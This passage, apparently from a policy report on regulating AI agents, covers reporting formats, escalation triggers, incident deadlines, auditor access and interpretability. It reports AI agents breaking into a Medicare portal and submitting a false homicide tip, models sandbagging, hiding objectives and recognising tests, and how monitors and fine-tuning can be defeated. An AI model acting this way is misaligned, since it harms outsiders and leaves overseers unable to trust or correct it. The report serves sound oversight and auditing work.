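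Platforms also made simpler errors. The template asked how accurate their automated moderation was in each EU language, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country. YouTube also supplied a link to a PDF instead of entering its user numbers. Trujillo and colleagues propose that software check every report against the template before publication. That would probably catch most of these errors, but not the mismatches in the table.

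Auditors can find many contradictions with arithmetic. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, suggest checking whether a report's figures add up, match the company's other filings, and are comparable with earlier reports. Instagram's first report under the Act gave a total of 76.3 million removals, but its listed categories added up to only 4.9 million. The rest were "other violations" with no breakdown. By the fourth report, the unexplained remainder had fallen to 147,746.

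A banking supervisor could require a quarterly file with the number of loan applications and their outcomes. Suppose the bank reports 10,000 applications, of which it approved 6,200 and refused 3,100, while applicants withdrew 500. Each figure is a whole number in the right field, so the file's format is valid, but 200 applications have no reported outcome. They may still be awaiting a decision, in which case the form needs a field for pending cases. The auditor should also check the bank's log against the credit bureau's list of queries, then recompute the totals from the log.

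### When the format itself is at fault

A poorly designed form can produce bad data even when a company tries to fill it in properly. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023), an audit of the database's first 100 days, found that platforms had no way to record that they had restricted an account rather than a post. Many entered "other" and typed their own descriptions, which were too varied to compare. The data in optional fields was worse, and none of the eight platforms filled in the language of the content.

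The list of categories is also a problem. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that the catch-all category for other breaches of a platform's terms has subcategories, such as age restrictions and prohibited goods, which overlap with more specific categories on the list. If a post fits a specific category and the platform's terms forbid it, the platform can truthfully choose either that category or the catch-all.

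In a test of how well the list fits platforms' actual rules, a language model sorted 447 policy documents from 31 services into the 17 categories. It assigned the catch-all more often than any other category, in 21.4% of cases, although it had no legal risk to avoid. This is weak evidence, because a human annotator agreed with only about 30% of the specific categories the model assigned in a sample. But the published list clearly contains overlapping categories. A regulator would probably find such problems if it first tested the form on shared case files, as with any other draft rule.

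### Whether to fix a format in law

The best argument for fixed formats is that they make contradictions easy to find. Three researchers compared eight of the world's largest platforms using public files, whereas for earlier comparisons they had to extract figures from the reports by hand. Fixed formats also let software developers test their own products automatically. MCP now has official conformance tests, according to GitHub (2026), but a program that passes them may still send an unapproved payment.

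But a law changes much more slowly than software. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) announced in November that MCP is moving to two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. Two new versions should therefore appear before the loan agent's duties begin that December. A regulator can avoid much of the problem by stating in the rule what information a message must carry and putting the field names in an annex that is easier to amend. Banks would also need time to switch. MCP's policy keeps outgoing features available for at least twelve months, and a regulator could accept older formats for the same period.

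Fixed formats might also favour established companies. If a law named MCP, the people who maintain the protocol would partly decide what counts as compliance, and large firms can more easily spare staff to help maintain it. A form designed around big companies can also suit others badly. Ranucci and colleagues found that Wikipedia's policies matched only two of the fourteen specific categories, yet Wikipedia has to use the same list as Facebook. But an open format could help a small software firm sell its agent to many banks without building a separate connection for each. None of these studies measured the effect on competition, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

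The most serious objection is that companies may comply with the format but neglect its purpose. The social media platforms filed hundreds of millions of valid records, yet the public still can't tell how many moderation decisions some of them made. The records omit some information by design. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which examined what the database's records preserve, doesn't consider these gaps a defect, because the database exists to provide transparency at scale and must exclude personal data. But an outsider who can't see a post can't check whether the platform put it in the right category.

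A banking supervisor is better placed because it can demand the loan files and compare them with the bank's reports. It should require the bank to explain any mismatch by a deadline and treat an unexplained mismatch as a breach. If the supervisor could make only one field a legal requirement, the case number would be a good choice. Its meaning will stay the same whatever happens to MCP, and it lets an auditor match a payment to its approval and a reported refusal to the applicant's file.

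## Setting and testing escalation triggers

An escalation trigger is a stated condition under which a system must stop, hand over to a person or prompt a report. It is meant to work sooner than a case number, which lets an auditor match a refusal to its file months after the applicant was refused. The loan agent's deferral rule has three such conditions: a low or missing confidence score, no file from the credit bureau, and a gap of more than 20% between stated and recorded income.

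### The parts of a trigger

A drafter has to specify the condition, who or what detects it, the deadline, who must be told, and the action that must follow. The deferral rule specifies all of these except the deadline. If the loan officer is on leave, an application could sit in the queue for a month without breaching the rule. A better version would allow two working days, then pass the case to a second officer and tell the applicant about the delay.

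AI companies use similar triggers on their own models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, that monitors models for attempts to escape a test environment or gain unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That person doesn't have to respond immediately because the software has already stopped the task. Automatic stopping suits tests better than loan applications because abandoning a test does little harm.

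### Measurable conditions and matters of judgement

Software can tell whether a payment exceeds €20,000, and two auditors with the payment record will agree on the answer. But anyone who knows the limit can stay just below it. A condition that calls for judgement is harder to evade this way but also harder to check.

Article 73 of the AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, has a condition of the second kind. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Providers that already report incidents under equivalent EU rules, as many banks may,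 have to report only the fundamental-rights breaches, which are probably the hardest to recognise.

Suppose a bank that built its own loan agent notices on 3 March that refusals in one district have doubled. On 24 March a second analysis rules out the applicants' finances as the explanation, and on 14 April the bank's lawyers conclude that the agent has discriminated. Depending on when the bank "became aware", its report is due on 18 March, 8 April or 29 April. A bank that never ran the second analysis could argue that it never became aware.

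A regulator can reduce this problem by using a measurable condition to start the inquiry and leaving the conclusion to people. For example, the bank would have to open an assessment within two working days whenever a district's monthly refusal rate exceeds one and a half times the bank's average, and record a reasoned conclusion within ten. An auditor can check both dates and read the reasons. Some of these inquiries will be false alarms. If the bank refuses 31% of applicants on average, a district with 20 applications a month would exceed the threshold by chance about one month in 17.

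Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The bank can switch the agent off at once, but it should preserve the faulty version before repairing the agent.

### Handing a car back to its driver

Car regulation has a much more exact trigger. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate a car within its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. It has been in force since January 2021, and a United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties.

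The system must issue a "transition demand", a request that the driver take over, as soon as it detects unexpected roadworks or a fault. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough that the car could still stop beforehand if the driver did nothing. It must also issue one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

The regulation sets measurable criteria for whether a driver is ready to take over. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, have each indicated availability in the last 30 seconds. If the driver counts as unavailable, the system gives a warning, followed by a transition demand after at most 15 seconds. These signs don't guarantee that the driver is paying attention, since a driver can blink while daydreaming.

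The demand then runs to a timetable:

| Time since the demand | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Show a visual warning, with a sound or vibration, and keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the warning, with vibration if the car is moving |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not responded, begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" that brings the car to a stop |

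After a severe failure, the system may start the manoeuvre at once. Otherwise it should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s². A car that kept going at 130 km/h for the ten seconds after asking for help would cover about 360 metres, and another 160 while stopping. The system therefore has to be able to drive for more than half a kilometre after the request.

A recorder must log each demand and its reason, how the driver switched the system off, and any minimum risk manoeuvre, emergency manoeuvre, severe failure or detected collision. Every entry includes the date, the time to within one second and the software version. The recorder needs protection against tampering, and the driver can't activate the system unless the recorder is working.

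After a crash, an investigator can use these entries to check whether the car gave the driver roughly ten seconds before starting its manoeuvre. The required entries don't include the escalated warning, so the authorities can check the four-second rule only by testing the car. The ten-second rule sets a minimum wait but no maximum, so a car that waits twenty seconds still complies with it.

The regulation works partly because a stationary car is usually safer than a moving one that nobody is driving. A loan application has no comparably safe default. Approving or refusing it automatically could be the wrong decision, and holding it leaves the applicant without an answer, so the drafter has to decide how long a delay is acceptable.

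### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The AI Act and California's SB 53 both set deadlines for telling a public authority about an incident, and both normally allow 15 days.

| Law and type of incident | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most serious incidents | 15 days after becoming aware | National market surveillance authority |
| AI Act, a death | 10 days after becoming aware | The same |
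| AI Act, a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware | The same |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police |

New York's RAISE Act sets a stricter limit of 72 hours, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). The laws also cover different events. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems on the EU market. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, as involving death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Ziosi lists how to handle incident information among the choices California still has to make in carrying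 out SB 53.

Under both laws, the deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident. Customers harmed by a product may complain, and journalists may notice. Kwon and Casper point out that systems used only inside a company produce no such signals, so regulators depend on what the company chooses to disclose. In two incidents in 2026, AI agents that companies ran internally affected outsiders who did not know an AI was involved.

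### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia tip

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

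The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

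The second incident began on 18 July. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in a form suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

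| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| From the event to the company's discovery | Up to 54 days | More than two months |
| From discovery to telling the body affected | At least 29 days | Less than three weeks |
| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

The Philadelphia breakdown is less certain because it relies on press reports that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. Mitchell (2026) summarises these reports in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*.

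Detection failed in both cases, and that failure accounts for most of the delay. OpenAI had records of the breach but discovered it only when reviewing old runs, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. A simple trigger could have prevented the false tip by stopping the agent before it submitted any form on an outside website. The trigger would also have stopped harmless searches, but that hardly matters in a test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action Anthropic had found.

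The rules were also too narrow. Neither incident involved a high-risk system on the EU market, and neither appears to meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Australia has no dedicated AI safety law yet, although its government plans one for 2027. Since none of these laws appears to have set a reporting deadline for either incident, it is hard to say that either delay broke one.

OpenAI would have missed a 15-day deadline had one applied. Counting from 12 August, its report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and then give a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report in such cases. OpenAI apologised for both the access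 and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

A shorter reporting deadline would not have reduced the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach. If the deadline runs only from discovery, a company that rarely checks its agents' records will seldom have to report anything. A regulator could, for instance, require companies to scan every agent run with internet access within seven days, and count the reporting deadline from the day that scan was due. The rule should also name a contact point that someone monitors 24 hours a day. The email to Services Australia shows that the authorities also need to test their own handling of reports.

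### Too many alerts

A duty to scan every run raises the problem of volume. Suppose an AI company's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 10 are seriously harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- real alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 a day
- false alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 a day

Only about one in a thousand of the detector's alerts is real. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes about 333 hours a day, the work of nearly 50 people, and the detector still misses a harmful action every other day. Yet it would satisfy a rule that required 95% detection and at most 0.1% false alarms. For one alert in ten to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.0009%, more than a hundred times lower than the rule's limit.

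Companies can add a second detector that examines only the alerts from the first. If it keeps 95% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 109 alerts a day remain, which one person can review in under four hours. But the two detectors together miss about one harmful action in ten, while the first alone misses one in twenty. The calculation assumes that the detectors make unrelated mistakes, and two built on the same model may well miss the same things.

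Anthropic searched in two stages for cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million. People would have needed about 170 working years to read those at two minutes each, so Anthropic had Claude read them. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

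Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but the test is small. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty.

The bank has far fewer cases to review. If one in ten of its 40,000 applications a year meets a deferral condition and an officer spends 12 minutes on each of those, the reviews take 800 hours, about half of one person's working year. A regulator can reasonably require human review of every alert from the loan agent, but the same requirement for a company with 10 million actions a day would mostly lead to hurried reviews. For that company, the rule could let software block flagged actions first and require people to review a random sample of the blocks, along with the most serious ones.

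### Testing a trigger with planted cases

An auditor can test a trigger by planting cases whose correct handling they already know and following each one to the end. For the loan agent, the auditor might submit 100 invented applications over a month without telling the loan officers. Sixty should go to an officer, including some with an income gap of 21%, and the other forty should not, including some with a gap of 19%. One person at the bank keeps a list of the invented applications so that the bank doesn't pay out any money on them or count them in its statistics.

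The auditor then measures four things. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Misses | 3 of the 60 cases never reached an officer |
| False alarms | 2 of the 40 cases went to an officer without meeting a condition |
| Delay | Half of the 57 cases that reached an officer did so within 3 hours; one took 4 days |
| Action taken | In 2 of those 57 cases, the agent sent its decision before the officer had decided |

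The last two rows matter because the rest of a trigger can fail even when its detector works perfectly. The longest delay is also more useful to the auditor than the average, which would obscure the applicant's four-day wait.

If the trigger misses 3 of 60 planted cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. By the formula for sampling faults, an auditor who wants 95% confidence that the trigger catches at least 95% of such cases needs 59 planted cases and no misses. To measure rare false alarms, the auditor has to count them in thousands of ordinary actions, because at a rate of 0.1%, forty harmless cases would almost certainly produce none.

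Planted cases test only the kinds of failure the auditor thought of, and only where the auditor planted them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed one incident because it left out another set of transcripts, from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Planting cases among the 141,000 would not have exposed this gap. An auditor should therefore plant cases in every environment where agents run, including those the company believes have no internet access.

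A model may also behave better if it recognises a test. The auditor can avoid this by feeding the detector an invented record of a harmful action instead of trying to provoke the model into one. Evaluators working inside an AI company could test its internal monitoring the same way.

An auditor can use a drill to test a trigger that depends on judgement, such as Article 73's. The auditor gives compliance staff an invented case file in instalments, for example the three findings about the district with doubled refusals, and asks after each one whether they would report. The auditor records when they decide to report and checks whether two teams with the same file choose the same day. The auditor could also send the resulting report to the authority, marked as a drill, to test whether anyone there reads it in time.

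### Whether the human reviewer helps

Many triggers refer a case to a person, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. This requirement applies to the loan agent from December 2027. Providers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But having an override button and a training course doesn't show that the officers catch mistakes.

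Experiments suggest that many reviewers, even experts, tend to follow an AI's suggestions when they are wrong. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to about 46%. Loan officers work with different material and have more time for some cases, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but it would be unwise to assume that they are immune.

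Rare problems are even harder to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, the lowest rate tested. Real alerts are ten times rarer than that among the company's 10,000 daily alerts. If reviewers also missed 30%, they would wrongly dismiss about 3 of the 9.5 real ones. The combined system would then catch fewer than 7 of the 10 harmful actions, although its detector catches 95%.

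Planted cases can reduce the problem as well as measure it, because they make real-looking alerts more common and let reviewers learn from their mistakes. Airports do this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

A regulator could measure automation bias at the bank by giving officers a set of files on which the agent's recommendation is wrong, and showing the recommendation to only half of the officers. If those who decide unaided get 85% right and those who see the recommendation get 55% right, seeing it lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on those files. The regulator could set a maximum gap, and require any bank that exceeds it to have officers record their own decision before they see the agent's. Banks will object that this gives up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. The objection is weak for the minority of cases that the agent refers to an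 officer, since the bank has already agreed that those cases need a person's judgement.

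## Deciding when an auditor needs access to the model itself

An auditor can test the loan agent by adding invented applications to its queue, which only requires sending inputs and observing what happens. Black-box tests like this are enough for many requirements, but they work less well when failures are very rare or when a model behaves differently because it has recognised a test.

### What a clean test result establishes

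An auditor who runs 3,000 independent tests on a model and sees no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests.

At a failure rate just under that limit, 10 million uses of the model would still produce about 10,000 failures. That hardly matters if the failures are clumsy sentences, but even one failure that gives usable advice on making a weapon is too many. Even 30 million clean tests would only lower the limit to about one failure in 10 million uses.

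The limit also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real applicants have income from several countries and the agent mishandles half of them, but the auditor's invented applicants all have ordinary jobs. The agent could pass all 3,000 tests and still mishandle 0.5% of real applications, five times the limit. The auditor can avoid this by drawing test cases from real applications, which requires access to the bank's records but not to the model.

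### Models that recognise tests

Realistic test cases don't help if the model can still tell that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises research in which frontier models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use much better than chance. Some models mention in their written reasoning that they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that counting these mentions gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

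The evidence is less clear on how much recognition changes what models do. The same paper cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress its remarks about being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open models in which adding or deleting such remarks had at most small effects on the models' answers. It also cites another study in which the effects differed in size and direction from model to model. Transluce's finding that models were slightly more cautious with users who appeared to be AI lab staff also suggests a small average effect.

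A small average can still hide the cases an auditor cares about. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of the 3,000 tests then provide information about ordinary use, so a clean result rules out only failure rates above about 1%. There could still be as many as 100,000 failures in 10 million uses. The auditor usually can't make this correction, because nobody knows what share of the tests the model recognised.

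According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model so often remarked on being tested that the results would be unreliable. In Zhao's terms, the claim was undecidable. A good rule would let an auditor in this position ask for more access, since an experiment like Anthropic's requires altering the model's activations.

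### What each further kind of access adds

A company can show the auditor how likely the model was to write each possible next word. Suppose the loan agent refuses an application 0.1% of the time. An auditor who sees only the answers would need to repeat the query about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing one refusal, while one who also sees the probabilities could read the refusal rate from a single query. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes this as "grey-box" access, between black-box and white-box. It helps less with a model that reasons at length before answering, because its answer then depends on reasoning that varies between runs.

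**Gradients.** With an image model, the auditor can use gradients to adjust each pixel slightly in the direction that makes a failure more likely. Text is harder to attack because a word can't change slightly, so the auditor uses gradients to shortlist substitutions and then tries them. Casper and colleagues explain that such searches find inputs that look like gibberish, which a human tester would almost never try. Some of these inputs, developed on open models, also worked against GPT-4 and Claude 2, so an auditor without access to a model's internals can sometimes use an open model as a stand-in.

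The auditor can also search for failures by changing the activations directly. This is more efficient than searching through input text, but a failure found this way may not correspond to any text an applicant could type. The method is therefore more useful for reassuring the auditor when a model withstands it than for proving a fault.

**Fine-tuning.** Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying ability often remains. In several studies that Casper and colleagues cite, further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An auditor who fine-tunes the model can find out what a thief, or a customer allowed to fine-tune it, could get it to do. A company can allow fine-tuning without handing over the weights, as OpenAI did when it offered fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 through an interface.

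**Activations.** Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to the user's politics. Black-box tests can only supply examples of it doing so or not. Casper and colleagues regard it as stronger evidence that the model will treat conservative and liberal users alike if a classifier trained on its activations can't tell them apart. An auditor could look for applicants' ethnicity in the loan agent's model in the same way. But detecting ethnicity wouldn't prove that the model uses it, and a poor classifier might miss it.

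Researchers who searched widely used training sets have found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. The way a developer trains a system can also reveal a problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes how Facebook's news feed, around 2017, weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes. Posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had seen the weighting could have asked about it earlier. Auditors can't determine how a system behaves from either kind of evidence, because developers can train very different models from the same data or with the same procedure.

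### The case for more access and the reply

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 for giving outside auditors more than black-box access, which was nearly all that those auditing the leading closed models had at the time. They reasoned that an auditor can prove a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but no finite number of queries can prove that none exists. An auditor who understood the model's computations could find evidence that a failure won't occur. They acknowledged that thorough analysis of this kind had worked only for simple tasks, so part of their case depended on future research.

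*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum, partly because auditors need less technical skill to use it. Broader access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system, which could remove the company's competitive advantage or help attackers. The paper accepts that queries reveal nothing about developers' intentions or working practices. It proposes that regulators first decide what an audit has to show, then work out how much further access it requires.

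The two papers agree that auditors need to query the system and that queries are sometimes not enough. Starting from the requirement suits a drafter because it gives the auditor a specific reason to ask for more access. But an auditor who must justify each request in advance may never find a problem that nobody suspected.

EU rules for general-purpose models have left the matter vague. A code of practice that helps providers comply with the AI Act promises outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without defining it in detail. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which they believe match the code's different standards:

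| Level | Access to the model | Information, for example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries with filters on or off, written reasoning, a version without safety training | Standing instructions, list of safeguards, sensitive topics in the training data | At least 20 working days |
| 2 | Also probabilities, sampling settings and fine-tuning | Also how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 working days |
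| 3 | Also activations, gradients and custom training methods | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

They consider level 2 clearly within companies' reach. From public information, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026. Practice fell short even of level 1, since outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week to test it. One kind of access rarely makes up for a lack of another. Access to all the training data won't necessarily reveal a hidden trigger in the weights, and an evaluator with only a week can't make much use of the weights.

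### Searching for flaws that someone has hidden

Researchers have tested different kinds of access by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic that used a model trained to exploit errors in the automated system that scores answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which had only black-box access and no training data, did not. The experiment is good evidence that wider access helps auditors, but it can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more.

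A later game was much harder for the auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities during tests. One team prepared five versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to work out which versions were sandbagging.

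The second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but judged only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed. It still misjudged three of the five, which is no better than it would have done by accusing every model.

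Fine-tuning was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an auditor could mistake them for sandbaggers. A regulator can avoid this problem by setting a limit on what a model can do after fine-tuning, because the auditor then doesn't need to decide whether the model was sandbagging. The auditor needs correct answers from the same kind of test, because training on other tasks didn't work. Taylor and colleagues also warn that sandbagging controlled by a password may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises in other ways.

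The largest comparison of auditing tools so far was less favourable to white-box access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and trained them not to confess. An automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

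With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied fragments of plain text. The model under investigation then continued these fragments outside the usual chat format. On one group of easier models, this black-box method succeeded in 86.6% of runs, while white-box tools raised the average success rate only from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest models, the black-box tools' advantage also largely disappeared.

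These results may understate what white-box tools can do for a skilled person. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator then failed to use, and they didn't test searches of the training data. The results also suggest that a regulator should define black-box access carefully, because the most successful tools depended on having the model continue raw text or on choosing the opening words of its reply, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

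### What EU law gives an auditor

The bank's supervisor has only limited rights to examine the model behind the loan agent. Under Article 74(13) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, it can get source code on a reasoned request if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. It must first have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. The high-risk requirements don't apply to the loan agent until December 2027, so the supervisor can hardly use this power before then.

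Source code may also be the wrong thing to ask for. The agent's code would reveal the bank's filters and thresholds, but the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which the paragraph doesn't mention. The European Commission's *Annex VII* expressly gives notified bodies access to a trained model and its relevant parameters as a last resort, but loan agents don't go through a notified body. The supervisor might rely on its general product-safety powers, which Article 74 preserves, but a bank that rents its model has no weights to hand over.

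The AI Office has much stronger powers over the AI company. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it evaluate general-purpose models, including to investigate systemic risks. The Office must first consult the board of member states' representatives, and it must give reasons and a deadline when it requests access.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows much more access than the programming interfaces and source code that the article names. Access may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it. It may extend to everything the company's own employees can access. The Commission can also require the company to stop logging the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and prepare for them.

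The Digital Omnibus left Articles 74(13) and 92 unchanged, but the amending text on EUR-Lex adds Article 75a. Under this article, the AI Office can use the Article 74 power over source code for the AI systems it supervises, and can order companies to provide access to those systems and explain them. These powers do not cover banks' own lending systems. A company that does not comply with a formal decision requiring information faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

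The AI Office can examine the rented model's weights only to check the AI company's compliance or investigate systemic risks, and the loan agent's unfair refusals at one bank probably fall under neither. The supervisor is responsible for investigating the refusals but has no clear right to experiment on the model. Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model, although the Office decides which information is relevant.

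### Theft, trade secrets and expertise

AI companies worry that wider access could lead to their models being stolen. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the company's filters and train away its refusals. But an auditor can work without a copy. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one, which stays on the company's servers. For some work, the auditor could visit the company instead.

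Keeping the weights on the company's servers reduces the risk of theft but doesn't remove it. Charnock and colleagues note that someone can work out a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities, and that gradients and activations might help reconstruct some of the weights. They recommend recording what evaluators do, which conflicts with the Commission's power to have logging switched off. A log held by the Commission or a third party would let someone investigate a suspected theft without revealing the tests to the company.

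Trade secrets raise a similar problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says the training procedure is arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial product. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. That is plausible, although an evaluator who works for several companies could also pass on ideas unintentionally. These risks justify confidentiality rules and limits on who sees what, but not ruling out access altogether.

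The shortage of expertise is harder to solve. The specialists in the sandbagging game spent 240 hours on five models and misjudged most of them, and few banking supervisors employ anyone who could do better. The Digital Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but gives no figure. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence. Many qualified experts work with those companies, so a strict reading could exclude much of the field.

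### Writing the access into the rule

A regulator worried about dangerous abilities in a general-purpose model could set out the access in stages. The figures here are for illustration:

> For at least 20 working days before release, the company must let the auditor query the model with its filters on and off, choose the opening words of its replies, see the probability of each possible next word, and fine-tune a copy on up to 100 examples. The weights may stay on the company's servers. If the auditor cannot decide whether the model meets a stated requirement and explains why, the company has five working days to let the auditor's programs read and alter the model's activations. A company that refuses fails that requirement. If the company changes the model before release, the auditor may repeat any test.

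The last sentence is there because companies often keep working on a model until shortly before release, so the auditor might otherwise approve a different version from the one the public gets. Under the rule, the auditor only has to explain why the existing evidence can't settle the matter, and doesn't have to prove in advance that something is wrong.

An auditor can check most requirements for the loan agent with far less access. Checking for missing reason codes doesn't require the model at all. To check whether the agent treats two districts alike, the auditor should start with the bank's records and paired applications, and ask for the model's internals only if the results are ambiguous or the model appears to recognise the tests. The bank can't grant access to the internals of a model it rents, so the regulator would have to require banks to secure that access in their contracts with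 AI companies.

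## Judging evidence from inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's weights and activations still has to interpret them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, have developed methods for this. Auditors can often use the results to decide where to look, but the results rarely prove that a model meets a requirement.

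### Probes

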